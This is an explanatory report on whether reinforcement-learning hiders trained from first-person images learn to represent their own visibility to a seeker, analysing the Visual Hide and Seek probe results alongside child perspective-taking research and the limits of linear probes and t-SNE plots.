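# Whether hide-and-seek agents trained from pixels learn to represent what a rival can see

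## The game, the agents and the question

Researchers use hide-and-seek, among other games, to study how artificial agents learn to cope with an opponent. One agent, the hider, tries to avoid capture while another, the seeker, pursues it through a space with obstacles to hide behind. In the version considered here, the hider receives only an egocentric observation, meaning the image from a camera at its own position and heading, with no map or coordinates. Some hiders trained this way survive far longer than they would by moving at random. Their networks may have learned to encode what the seeker can see, including whether the hider itself is in sight, or they may have learned to run from anything that looks like a seeker without encoding the seeker's view at all.

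In this setting, the seeker sees the hider when the hider's body is within the seeker's field of view and nothing solid stands between them. The word "see" does not imply that the seeker experiences anything. Two facts of this sort matter to a hider. S means that the seeker is visible to the hider, and H, or self-visibility, means that the hider is visible to the seeker. S can hold without H, as when the hider watches the seeker from behind.

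### Learning from reward, and from images

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action such as moving forward or turning left, and receives a number, the reward. The network that turns the observation into an action is the policy. Training adjusts the policy so that the rewards add up to as much as possible. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *V-Simba*, give the usual formal version, in which the best policy maximises the expected value of

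r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum doesn't specify how to earn the rewards, so the network has to learn to extract whatever it needs from its observations as a side effect of learning to increase the sum.

The basic theory assumes that the agent has access to the complete state of its world, but a camera shows only part of it. An image shows one side of each object and nothing behind obstacles or behind the agent, so two different situations can produce the same image. Researchers call such a problem partially observable. In hide-and-seek, the missing information is often the seeker's position, which decides the game. Some agents have a recurrent state, made up of activations carried over from one time step to the next, which can retain information about things that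 have gone out of view. Other agents respond only to the current image.

Images also contain far more numbers than state descriptions. Placing two agents on a flat floor takes only six numbers, two coordinates and a heading for each. The network of Kim and colleagues takes in three colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers, none of which is a position. *V-Simba* links partial observability to slower learning and poorer generalisation in agents trained from images. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) adds that a single image tends to be less informative for learning than a single state description, so training needs more images.

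In *Dream to Fly*, Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025) showed how hard it can be to learn drone racing from pixels. They trained PPO and SAC, two standard algorithms that learn from experience without building a model of the environment, on images of 64 by 64 pixels. After 20 million steps, neither had achieved meaningful flight on any of the three tracks. DreamerV3, which learns to predict its surroundings and then practises inside those predictions, mastered all three, but needed about 240 hours of training. Drones are a hard case because the policy must set thrust and rotation continuously, whereas a hider may have only five moves to choose from. Learning from pixels also doesn't always reduce performance. The method in *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) matched state-based performance on every task its developers tried.

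A hider given coordinates for both agents and the obstacles can work out H with a short geometric calculation, but with pixels, its network first has to find the seeker in the picture and work out which way it is facing.

### Hide-and-seek as a test

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling*, a paper on hide-and-seek robots, that psychologists use hiding games to study what children understand about other people's vision. *The development in very young children of tacit knowledge concerning visual perception* describes a study in which researchers visited 60 children aged one to three at home and gave them several kinds of task. In some, the child had to get another person to see something, for instance by pointing. In others, the child had to work out what the person was already looking at, or hide an object from the person. Hiding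 oneself is the same problem as hiding an object, except that the object is one's own body.

In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a hider to avoid a seeker that chases it among obstacles that block sight. The hider received no explanation of the game. It earned 0.001 for every step it survived and lost 1 when the seeker collided with it, which ended the episode. Only two of the seven variants added a reward that depended on what the seeker could see.

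If a network trained only on survival encodes H, that representation is emergent, meaning that the network contains the information although no label or loss required it. The robots in the 2021 paper do not meet this definition because their designers trained a predictor on recordings of the seeker's view. That can show that the skill is teachable, but not that it would arise without such training. The variants with a visibility reward are an intermediate case, because H affected the reward but the network never had to predict H.

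### Two levels of perspective taking

The developmental psychologist John Flavell and colleagues divided perspective taking into two levels. Level 1 is knowing what another person can see, and level 2 is knowing how it looks from that person's position. *What factors influence level-2 visual perspective-taking ability in 4-year-old children?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic tests, in which an experimenter sits opposite a three-year-old. For level 1, the experimenter holds up a card with a dog on one side and a cat on the other, and the child has to say which animal the experimenter sees. For level 2, the two look at a picture of a turtle, and the child has to say whether it appears upright or upside down to the experimenter. Three-year-olds did well on the card and much worse on the turtle. For adults, a numeral on a table illustrates level 2, since a 6 seen from one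 side is a 9 from the other.

According to Flavell's review of the field, *Cognitive Development* (1999), children grasp early in the preschool years that a person sees an object if and only if the person's eyes are open and pointing roughly towards it, with no obstacle in the way. With a camera in place of the eyes, this rule is very nearly the definition of H. Self-visibility is therefore a level-1 matter, since it depends on where the seeker is, which way it faces and what stands between it and the hider. A hider would need level 2 only to reconstruct the picture in the seeker's camera.

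The two levels also seem to rely on different mental processes. *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking* (Surtees, Apperly and Samson, 2013) reviews experiments in which adults judged whether another person could see an object. The angle between the two viewpoints did not affect how hard this was, which fits a process of tracing the other person's line of sight. Judging how a numeral looked to someone else got harder as the angle grew, as if the adults were mentally rotating themselves into the other person's position. By then, chimpanzees, goats, dogs and scrub-jays had shown level-1 abilities, but no nonhuman animal had shown level 2.

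Children's results on Level 2 tasks are less regular. Ding and colleagues gave 163 four-year-olds a picture-matching task and found that scores were lowest at 90 degrees and higher at 180. Scores also depended on whether the objects were Lego figures or geometric solids, but the two conditions differed in too many ways to show why. A result on one such task is weak evidence that anyone has a general ability, and the same caution applies to claims about hiders.

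Flavell also describes a dispute about infants that applies almost unchanged to networks. A baby who checks where an adult's eyes are pointing may understand that the adult sees things, or may only have learned to predict what people do next from the direction of their gaze. Saying that a network encodes H is a weaker claim than either, because it means only that the information can be read from the network.

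### Reading a fact out of a network

Each layer of a policy network turns an input image into a list of numbers, called activations, that serves as the network's internal representation of the image. A single number may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, so researchers train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict a given fact from the whole list. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it.

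Suppose that one layer of a trained hider has 512 units, so that every frame yields 512 activations. The researcher freezes the network, lets the hider play, and stores the activations for several thousand frames. The game engine holds the true positions of everything, so it can supply a yes/no label for each frame, H or not H. A logistic regression then learns one weight for each activation, plus a constant b, and computes

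p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂ + b.

The h's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and p is the estimated probability that the seeker has the hider in view. A p above one half counts as a yes. The researcher fits these 513 numbers on some of the frames and scores the probe on the remaining, held-out frames, because a probe can do well on its training frames by memorising them. If it labels 800 of 1,000 held-out frames correctly, its accuracy is 80%.

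Whether 80% accuracy is high depends on the baseline. If the hider is in view in 70% of frames, a probe that always answers yes scores 70%. A more demanding comparison is the untrained-network baseline, the accuracy a probe reaches on a network with random weights. A probe result for a trained hider means little without this baseline, which can be surprisingly high. Alain and Bengio found that passing pictures of handwritten digits through random, untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

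It also helps to be clear about what "encode" can mean. A network without memory cannot add information about H to an image. In the notation of information theory,

I(H; activations) ≤ I(H; image),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Whatever a probe finds in the activations was already somewhere in the pixels. Training can change how accessible it is. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside the raw code of an image file: the code holds more information, but only the photograph is any use to somebody who needs to run. A network that encodes H has turned pixels into something from which a weighted sum can recover the answer.

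That is also why the probe is linear. A large nonlinear probe might compute H from activations that hold little more than a rough copy of the image, and the policy would then be wrongly credited with representing H. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) gives another reason. The later parts of a language model begin by taking weighted sums of the activations, so a linear probe reads them much as the model does. The fully connected layers of a hider's policy also begin with weighted sums, so if a linear probe can read H from the activations, the next layer could too.

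### Encoding and using

Even if a probe can read H from one layer, the next layer may not use it. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of probing in language research, that the probe and the network are trained separately. A successful probe shows that the activations correlate with a fact, but not that the fact affects the network's output. A hider could encode H only because H correlates with something the hider does respond to, such as how large the seeker looks in the image.

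Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a language model navigate a small text maze, where it had to fetch a key and pass through a locked door. Before the model began to reason, probes could tell with 100% accuracy whether it was carrying the key, which is unsurprising because the prompt stated it. Directly editing highly decodable activations gave the researchers only limited control over the model's next move. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but went that way anyway. After reasoning, the model's position was harder to decode (exact accuracy fell from 34.8% to 13.1%), yet its actions fitted the decoded beliefs better.

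A similar gap between having information and acting on it appears when the information concerns other agents. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) placed language models in a simulated house where each agent knew things its partners did not. On the harder half of the tasks, Gemini-Pro passed the questions about its partners' knowledge in 63.3% of runs but completed the task in 6.7%. This is only an analogy, because answering a question is different from having a probe recover the information from a network's activations.

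Two separate questions arise for a hider trained from pixels. The first is whether its network encodes the seeker's view or the hider's own visibility, which probes can help answer. The second is whether the hider's actions depend on that information. Answering this requires behavioural evidence and ideally a causal intervention, in which a researcher changes an internal activation and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

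Few studies have examined either question in agents that hide using images. *Visual Hide and Seek* is the central one. In the better-known hide-and-seek game that the AI company OpenAI released the same year, agents received object states from the simulator, so they never had to find a seeker in an image. Most other evidence comes from related games with different rules, inputs or opponents, and its relevance to a pixel-trained hider depends on how closely those games resemble visual hide-and-seek.

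## What one first-person image can tell a hider about being seen

A little geometry makes the definitions of S and H exact. Treat each agent as a point with a heading, and draw a straight line between the two points. The line is clear if no obstacle crosses it. Let α be the angle between the hider's heading and the direction of the seeker, and β the angle between the seeker's heading and the direction of the hider. In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen and colleagues gave both agents a 120-degree field of view, so each camera covers 60 degrees on either side of straight ahead. Then

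S = the line is clear, and α is at most 60 degrees;

H = the line is clear, and β is at most 60 degrees.

The same line appears in both definitions because a wall that blocks the hider's view of the seeker also blocks the seeker's view of the hider. The angles are separate, so turning the hider on the spot changes α but not β. S and H are therefore correlated but not equal.

Bodies have width, so the definitions are slightly inexact. A hider at a corner may see the seeker's shoulder while the seeker's camera, further back behind the wall, shows nothing of the hider. Chen and colleagues give no rule for labelling half-hidden bodies. Treating each agent as a point is accurate enough for what follows.

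### What one frame settles

S and H can combine in four ways.

| | H: the seeker sees the hider | not H: the seeker does not see the hider |
|---|---|---|
| **S: the seeker is in the frame** | The agents face each other across open ground | The hider watches the seeker's back or side |
| **not S: the seeker is not in the frame** | The seeker watches the hider from behind or from the side | An obstacle stands between them, or both look elsewhere |

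If the seeker is in the frame, the line of sight must be clear, so H depends only on β. A network can estimate β from the picture if the seeker's front looks different from its back. It must do more than tell front from back, though, because H changes at 60 degrees, and a seeker turned 50 degrees away looks much like one turned 70 degrees away, especially at a distance.

If the seeker is not in the frame, the image contains only indirect evidence about H. When the map never changes, the background shows roughly where the hider is standing, and some places are more exposed than others. Remembering where the seeker was a moment ago would help more, but these hiders had no such memory, and Chen and colleagues attribute many of the hiders' captures to that.

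The rules of the game also make S and H agree more often than they would by chance. The agents start each episode facing each other, even if an obstacle separates them, so S and H are either both true or both false in the first frame. After that, a seeker that sees the hider moves towards it, which keeps β small while the line between them stays clear. S is true without H mainly when the seeker is searching in the wrong direction.

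It is uncertain whether the 2019 hiders could see which way the seeker was facing. The paper describes the seeker's speed, camera and rules of movement but not its body. The poster that Chen and colleagues presented at a robotics meeting in February 2020 doesn't describe its body either. The faster hider trained with a visibility reward approached the seeker from behind and stayed out of its view, which suggests that the seeker's heading was visible. This behaviour would be hard for a network that receives only the current image if the seeker looked the same from every side. Still, a fast hider that keeps close to a moving seeker will sometimes end up behind it by accident.

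### How much seeker detection achieves on its own

The following calculation is this report's own and uses illustrative rates, not experimental ones. Suppose the line of sight is clear in 60% of frames, and the two agents' headings are independent when it is clear. The task is to label each frame "seen" or "not seen", as a probe for H does.

Each camera covers 120 of 360 degrees, so if the agents' headings are random, each agent has the other in view in one third of the frames with a clear line of sight between them.

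- P(H) = 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.200
- P(S and H) = 0.6 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.067
- P(S and not H) = 0.6 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.133
- P(not S and H) = 0.6 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.133
- P(not S and not H) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.667

Always answering "not seen" is right in 80% of frames. Detecting the seeker doesn't improve on this, because a seeker in view is twice as likely to be looking elsewhere as at the hider, so "not seen" is still the better answer. Reading the seeker's heading raises accuracy to 86.7%. It gives the right answer in the 20% of frames where the seeker is in view (0.067 + 0.133 = 0.200), and answering "not seen" when the seeker is out of view is right in another 66.7% of all frames.

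**(b) Agents that usually face each other.** Now suppose that each agent has the other in its field of view in 90% of the frames with a clear line of sight between them.

- P(H) = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.540
- P(S and H) = 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486
- P(S and not H) = 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.054
- P(not S and H) = 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.054
- P(not S and not H) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.406

Always answering "seen", now the majority answer, is right 54% of the time. Answering "seen" only when the seeker is in the frame is right whenever S and H agree, which is 0.486 + 0.406 = 89.2% of frames. Using the seeker's heading as well corrects the 5.4% of frames in which the seeker is in view but looking away, raising accuracy to 94.6%.

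| Way of answering | (a) Random headings | (b) Usually facing each other |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer every time | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Detecting the seeker | 80.0% | 89.2% |
| Detecting it and reading its heading | 86.7% | 94.6% |

In case (b), detecting the seeker accounts for 35.2 of the 40.6 percentage points gained over the majority answer, though it requires no information about what the seeker sees. Detection works because the correlation between S and H is 0.78, compared with 0.17 in case (a). If the seeker looked the same from all sides, a network that used only the sight of the seeker could reach at most 89.2% accuracy. Even a perfect reading of the seeker's heading leaves an error of 5.4%, from frames in which the seeker sees the hider but is outside the picture.

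The hider's own movements change these limits. Chen and colleagues' basic hider learned to turn away from the seeker and then run. Suppose the seeker still faces the hider in 90% of the frames with a clear line of sight, but the fleeing hider faces the seeker in only 10% of them. The hider is in view as often as before, so always answering "seen" still scores 54%. The seeker now appears in 6% of all frames, so reading its heading perfectly raises the score only to 54.6%. The test can therefore be much harder for one hider than for another if each is tested on frames from its own play.

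A network that has learned only to find the seeker could therefore still score high for H. The best probes of 2019 reached about 95%, but Chen and colleagues do not report separate scores for frames where S and H disagree. A stricter test would use only frames with the seeker in view, with the hider visible to the seeker in half of them. Seeker detection alone would then score 50%, because it would give the same answer every time, while a network that encoded the seeker's heading could approach 100%. The seekers in the two halves should also be at similar distances. A seeker that has spotted the hider closes in on it, so a probe could otherwise predict H from the seeker's size in the image. S and H also differ when the seeker watches from outside the picture, but those frames can't show whether a network without memory has learned perspective taking, because they lack the information it would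 need.

### Children who cover their eyes

Young children often try to hide by covering their eyes while the rest of their body stays visible. One explanation is that they think "if I can't see you, you can't see me", which amounts to using S as the answer to H. Moll, Arellano and colleagues (2015), in *Preschoolers' mutualistic conception of seeing*, call this the ostrich fallacy and argue that children do not believe it.

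Much of the evidence comes from a 2012 study by the psychologists James Russell, Brioney Gee and Christina Bullard, which *Visual Hide and Seek* cites on the importance of knowing one's own visibility. The University of Cambridge's *windows to the self* describes how they tested possible explanations by elimination with children aged three and four. Nearly all the children believed they were hidden when they wore an eye mask. Most also thought that an adult in a mask was hidden from the researcher, even though neither the researcher's eyes nor the children's were covered. Children projecting their own view onto the researcher would not have given that answer, because they could see the adult themselves.

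The children might instead have believed that anyone who cannot see is invisible. To test this, the researchers used two pairs of goggles, one blacked out and one with a mirrored film that hid the wearer's eyes but let them see out. Only 7 of the 37 children understood how the mirrored pair worked. Six of those seven thought they were invisible in either pair, which suggests that hidden eyes mattered more than blindness, though seven children are very few. In another experiment, with nobody's eyes covered, many children said they were hidden when they looked away from the researcher, even if the researcher was looking at them, and that the researcher was hidden when the roles were reversed. Most children in another group also thought it reasonable for a puppet to hide by covering its eyes, so the belief doesn't come only from the excitement of the game.

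Russell's team concluded that children treat seeing a person as something two people do together, an experience that must be "shared and mutually known to be shared" (quoted in Jarrett, 2012, *Why do children hide by covering their eyes?*). The children accepted that the head and body of someone with covered eyes were visible, but thought the person was hidden. H concerns only the hider's body.

In the game's terms, the children's rule is roughly "seen only if S and H are both true". This is also the best rule for a hider with a single frame in cases (a) and (b) above. It should answer "seen" when the seeker is in the picture and facing the hider, and "not seen" otherwise. Children and hiders both get the answer wrong when someone they can't see is looking at them. The hider lacks the information to do better, but a child who covers their eyes in front of an adult knows the adult is there.

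The experiments could tell the explanations apart because they included cases where only one person could see the other. When a child covers their own eyes, the ostrich fallacy and the demand for eye contact both lead to the answer "hidden". When the child has a clear view of somebody who isn't looking back, the ostrich fallacy leads to "seen", while the demand for eye contact still leads to "hidden".

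In a study by Moll and colleagues, an experimenter covered a doll's eyes and asked sixteen three-year-olds whether they could see the doll and whether they could look at it. The children said yes to "look at" in 94% of cases but to "see" in only 58%. For objects such as a toy truck with its headlights covered, they said yes to "see" in 94%. The mistake therefore seems to concern seeing people, or dolls treated as people, which may be why children of the same age can do well on level-1 tasks about objects. In a second experiment, with slightly older children, the better they understood the phrase "each other", the less likely they were to say they could see someone whose eyes were covered (correlation −0.64). Moll and colleagues think the children are applying an idea about reciprocity too widely.

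Moll and colleagues differ from Russell's team on how far the idea extends. Suppose a child and an adult look at the same object from opposite sides of a one-way mirror that only the child can see through. On Russell's account, the child should deny that the adult sees the object, because the two have not made eye contact. Moll and colleagues expect the child to accept that the adult sees it, because they think reciprocity matters only when one person is looking at another.

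The children might also have misunderstood the question, taking "can you see her?" about a woman with covered eyes to mean "can she see you?". Moll and Khalulyan (2017), in *Not See, Not Hear, Not Speak*, asked 24 new children the second question. Almost all the answers were "no", more than when children were asked about their own sight, although the difference for seeing fell just short of statistical significance. Some children also denied being able to hear a humming adult whose ears were covered, so the demand for reciprocity isn't confined to vision. Children stop making the mistake about seeing by about the age of five.

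The result hardest to reconcile with the reciprocity account came from Khalulyan, Byrd and colleagues (2021), in *The role of eye contact in young children's judgments of others' visibility*. They predicted that autistic preschoolers, who tend to engage less in reciprocal exchanges, would readily say that they could see a person with covered eyes. Instead, 83% of the 12 autistic children denied it at least once, compared with 67% of the 36 other children. Children in both groups may have been confused, in which case their denials had nothing to do with reciprocity. Khalulyan and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because of the earlier link with "each other", but they note that their autistic group was small and that all of its members had received therapy, much of it focused on joint attention. Even if the children were confused, the ostrich fallacy would not explain their answers, because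 they had an unobstructed view of the person they said they couldn't see.

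## The Visual Hide and Seek experiment and its probe results

Chen and colleagues at Columbia University released *Visual Hide and Seek* in 2019 and published a version in the proceedings of the 2020 Conference on Artificial Life. They expected that a network trained only to survive would learn to represent the other agent, because survival depends on what that agent does. To test this, they trained hiders under seven conditions, measured how long each survived, and fitted linear probes for S and H to its network.

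### The game

The game runs on Unity, a commercial game engine. *Unity* (2018), which introduced the engine's toolkit for training agents, recommends such engines because many earlier simulators had unrealistic visuals or restricted the agent's perspective. The arena is a square of 14 by 14 units with obstacles. The hider moves at 2 units per second and the seeker at 1.5. The hider can move forward or backward, turn left or right, or stand still. The simulation runs at 50 frames per second and the hider repeats each action for six frames, so it makes about eight decisions a second.

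The seeker follows a script and does not learn. It moves towards the hider when the hider is in view. Otherwise, it goes to the hider's last known position, and if the hider isn't there, it patrols a fixed series of waypoints. The agents start at random positions, and an episode ends when they collide or after 1,000 steps.

Chen and colleagues do not say whether a "step" is one frame or one six-frame decision. It is probably a decision, which would make a full episode two minutes long. Untrained hiders in the basic game lasted 41 steps on average. If each step is a decision, that is 4.9 seconds, long enough for the seeker to travel 7.4 units. The average distance between two random points in a square of this size is 7.3 units, so the seeker would have had just enough time to reach a hider that was moving aimlessly. If each step is a frame, the seeker could have travelled only 1.2 units.

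The hider earns 0.001 for each step it survives, which adds up to 1 over a full episode, and loses 1 if the seeker catches it. Its total reward therefore ranges from about −1, if it is caught immediately, to +1, if it is never caught. A hider caught halfway through gets −0.5.

### The network and its training

The hider's policy is a small convolutional network, whose first layers slide filters across the image and respond to local patterns such as edges. The paper's main text mentions four convolutional layers, but its appendix lists three, with 32, 64 and 64 filters. These feed a fully connected layer of 512 units, after which the network splits into an actor branch and a critic branch, each with another 512 units. The actor branch ends in five outputs, one per action. The critic branch ends in a single number, an estimate of the reward still to come. The hider needs the critic only during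 training. The network has no recurrent state.

Chen and colleagues trained every hider from scratch with PPO for 8 million steps. PPO lets the agent play for a while, then compares the rewards that followed each action with the critic's estimates. It makes the actions that turned out better than estimated more likely, while limiting how far the policy can change in one update. Eight million steps are 8,000 full-length episodes, or about 200,000 episodes if each is as short as an untrained hider's. This is little training compared with OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, where agents began to build shelters after roughly 25 million episodes, according to *AgentGarten* (2026). But OpenAI's agents faced opponents that were also learning, while the visual hiders faced a scripted opponent.

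### Seven variants

The other six variants change the hider's speed, the seeker's behaviour, the maps or the reward.

| Variant | Hider's speed (units per second) | Seeker | Maps | Extra reward for staying out of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | Scripted patrol | Fixed | No |
| Faster hider | Accelerates | Scripted patrol | Fixed | No |
| Slower hider | 1 | Scripted patrol | Fixed | No |
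| Unpredictable seeker | 2 | Random search | Fixed | No |
| Unpredictable seeker and maps | 2 | Random search | Random | No |
| Visibility reward | 2 | Scripted patrol | Fixed | Yes |
| Visibility reward with faster hider | Accelerates | Scripted patrol | Fixed | Yes |

The faster hiders can accelerate at two units per second squared, and the paper gives no upper limit on their speed. The unpredictable seeker visits random places until it sees the hider, then heads straight for it. In the variant with random maps, the number and positions of the obstacles also change, so some maps offer a lot of cover and others almost none.

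The visibility reward adds 0.001 for every step in which the seeker does not see the hider and subtracts 0.001 for every step in which it does. With the ordinary reward for surviving included, the hider earns 0.002 for each step it is unseen and nothing for each step it is seen.

Chen and colleagues describe the basic hider as equal or similar in speed to the seeker, but by their own figures it is a third faster. It can therefore outrun the seeker in a straight chase as long as it has room. The slower hider is a third slower than the seeker.

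### How long the hiders survived

Chen and colleagues tested each trained hider over a series of episodes, recording its average survival time and how often it lasted the full 1,000 steps. The last column below follows from these two measures if each survived episode counts as 1,000 steps, and is not in their paper.

| Variant | Average steps, trained | Average steps, untrained | Episodes survived | Average steps in lost episodes |
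|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 500 | 41 | 45.36% | 85 |
| Faster hider | 526 | 42 | 34.02% | 282 |
| Visibility reward with faster hider | 406 | 35 | 32.99% | 114 |
| Unpredictable seeker | 277 | 45 | 22.68% | 65 |
| Visibility reward | 236 | 43 | 18.56% | 62 |
| Unpredictable seeker and maps | 291 | 48 | 17.53% | 140 |
| Slower hider | 73 | 46 | 1.03% | 63 |

No untrained hider survived an episode, so every variant learned something, though the slower hider gained only 27 steps. The basic hider survived the whole episode almost half the time and lost after about ten seconds on average in the rest, so its average of 500 steps, or about a minute, doesn't describe a typical episode. The faster hider survived fewer episodes but lasted more than three times as long in the ones it lost, so it ranks first on average steps and second on success.

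Chen and colleagues say they ran 100 episodes per variant, which would make each success rate a whole-number percentage. Instead, all seven rates fit counts out of 97: 44, 33, 32, 22, 18, 17 and 1. The paper does not explain the three missing episodes.

With 97 episodes, the standard error of a success rate p is

√(p(1 − p) / 97),

which comes to 5.1 percentage points for the basic hider. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 55%. The basic hider's lead of 11 points over the faster hider has a standard error of 7 points, so chance could easily account for it. The two faster hiders differ by one episode. Three of the remaining variants, those with 17, 18 and 22 survivals, are also too close to rank. Two differences are too large to dismiss in this way. The slower hider did far worse than all the others, and the hider with the visibility reward survived 27 points less often than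 the basic hider, even though both played the same game at the same speed. Chen and colleagues used the same random seed for all variants, so a comparison of matched episodes might separate some of the others, but they published only the totals.

### What the probes found

Chen and colleagues trained their probes on what they call mid-level features from each policy network. They don't name the layer, though the 512-unit layer shared by the actor and the critic is a natural candidate. One logistic regression predicted S, a task they call seeker recognition, and another predicted H, which they call awareness of self-visibility. The policy networks never received the labels. As a baseline, Chen and colleagues repeated both tests on untrained networks.

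| Variant | S: trained | S: untrained | S: gain | H: trained | H: untrained | H: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 90.83% | 76.83% | 14.00 | 75.17% | 64.42% | 10.75 |
| Faster hider | 89.67% | 72.92% | 16.75 | 77.92% | 60.17% | 17.75 |
| Slower hider | 83.50% | 78.33% | 5.17 | 81.08% | 68.92% | 12.16 |
| Unpredictable seeker | 96.42% | 77.83% | 18.59 | 94.58% | 64.92% | 29.66 |
| Unpredictable seeker and maps | 95.92% | 79.08% | 16.84 | 95.00% | 71.17% | 23.83 |
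| Visibility reward | 95.75% | 77.50% | 18.25 | 94.92% | 66.17% | 28.75 |
| Visibility reward with faster hider | 78.08% | 72.23% | 5.85 | 63.17% | 60.00% | 3.17 |

*Gains are in percentage points.*

Probe accuracy for H is about 95% in three variants and no higher than 81% in the other four. Two of the top three had no reward for staying out of view, so their result meets the definition of an emergent representation. The basic hider survived more episodes than any other variant but has the second-lowest accuracy for H, at 75%, compared with 91% for S. Part of that difference may come from frames in which the seeker is chasing from behind. In the three best variants, accuracy for H is less than two points below accuracy for S, so seeker detection alone might account for much of their accuracy for H.

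The slower hider scored higher on H than the faster hider, 81.08% against 77.92%, but the faster hider gained more over its untrained network, 17.75 points against 12.16. For S, a probe on an untrained network is already correct in 72% to 79% of frames.

*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) shows how much information random filters can preserve. Norton took three convolutional layers with the same filters as those in the hider's appendix, froze them at random weights, and trained only the later layers to play the video game Pong. Three agents trained with the same recipe reached average scores of +18.7, +18.4 and +14.1 out of a possible 21. The two best agents with trained filters scored about +20.5. The random filters had evidently kept enough information about the ball and the paddles for expert play. A seeker in an open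 arena is also a distinct shape in the image, so a fairly high baseline for S is unsurprising.

The reported accuracies imply a test set of 1,200 frames, since 27 of the 28 figures match a whole number of correct answers out of 1,200. The exception, 72.23%, may be a misprint for 72.25%. If the frames were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.5 points for an accuracy of 75% and just over 1 point for an accuracy of 95%. The gains of 24 to 30 points in the top group are far larger than these margins. The gain of 3.17 points for the visibility reward with the faster hider is smaller than the margin for a difference between two such accuracies, which is about 4 points, so the probes provide no good evidence that training made H easier to read in that variant. The true margins are wider, because consecutive frames of an episode look much alike and so carry less information than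 unrelated images.

Because the results are uneven, the wording of the finding matters. On their February 2020 poster, Chen and colleagues wrote that "some agents" learn to better infer their own visibility, which fits the table. In the abstract of the conference version, they wrote that agents exhibit "even the knowledge of its own visibility to other agents". That wording attributes more to the hiders than a probe can establish, and it omits the variants where the probe found little.

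### The t-SNE plots

Chen and colleagues also plotted the activations of the hider with the visibility reward and the hider with both that reward and greater speed. Each dot is one frame, and its colour shows whether S or H was true. The colours separate more clearly for the first hider, which Chen and colleagues take as qualitative support for the probe results.

They made the pictures with t-SNE, a method for arranging data with many dimensions on a flat page so that similar items end up close together. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, set out how it works. For each frame i, the method turns distances between activations into similarities:

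p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²).

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the activations for frames i and j, and the sum runs over all frames other than i. The width σᵢ determines how far frame i's neighbourhood extends. The user controls it through a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each frame. After averaging the two directions to get one similarity per pair, pᵢⱼ, the method computes a second similarity, qᵢⱼ, from the positions of the dots on the page. This one is proportional to 1 / (1 + D²ᵢⱼ), where D is the distance between two dots. The method then moves the dots around to make

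Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

as small as it can. The labels play no part in this and only colour the finished plot. If dots of one colour gather together, frames with the same label really do tend to have similar activations.

The t-SNE plot doesn't show how strongly the activations are grouped. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that the same plot, with perfectly separated clusters, can come from data whose clusters are arbitrarily weak. This is because adding the same constant to every squared distance in the first formula multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which leaves the similarities unchanged. Suppose that frames in the same group are 1 apart and frames in different groups are 2 apart. Adding 100 to the squared distances makes them 10.05 and 10.20 apart. The groups are now barely distinct, but the plot is identical.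 The plot does preserve which frames are nearer than others, but not by how much.

Poor separation in a t-SNE plot is also weak evidence. When Bergam and colleagues added one point to the middle of a dataset of 400 points in two clear clusters, the clusters vanished from the plot. A probe, moreover, needs only one weighted sum that separates H from not H, and that sum may account for a small share of the distances between activations. If most of the variation comes from the walls in the picture, t-SNE will group frames by location and mix the colours, even where a probe would score well.

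Successive frames of game footage have similar activations and usually the same label, so a short run of play will tend to form a patch of one colour whatever the network has learned. A plot for an untrained network would show how much of the separation comes from this, but Chen and colleagues don't include one. Their plots agree with the probe results but add little to them. For the same two hiders, the probes' accuracies for H were 94.92% and 63.17%.

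### What the paper leaves unstated

Chen and colleagues do not report how often H was true in the test frames, which makes the 95% accuracy hard to interpret. The untrained baselines provide a partial check. A probe that finds nothing useful in the activations can still always guess the more common answer, so an untrained accuracy of 65% suggests that this answer was right in at most about 65% of those frames. That figure can be compared with the 95% only if the trained and untrained networks processed the same frames.

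The published accuracies weakly suggest that the untrained hiders supplied the frames for their own baselines. The basic hider and the hider with the visibility reward played under identical rules, and their untrained accuracies for H were close, at 64.42% and 66.17%. The two faster hiders also shared their rules, and their untrained accuracies were 60.17% and 60.00%. The baselines for S match about as well. Because the visibility reward changed how the trained hiders moved, frames from their play should have produced less similar baselines. If the frames did come from the untrained hiders, the gains in the table combine what the network learned with how the scenes changed once the hider could play. Four pairs of numbers are too few to settle this, and the comparison would be even less reliable if each baseline used separate random weights.

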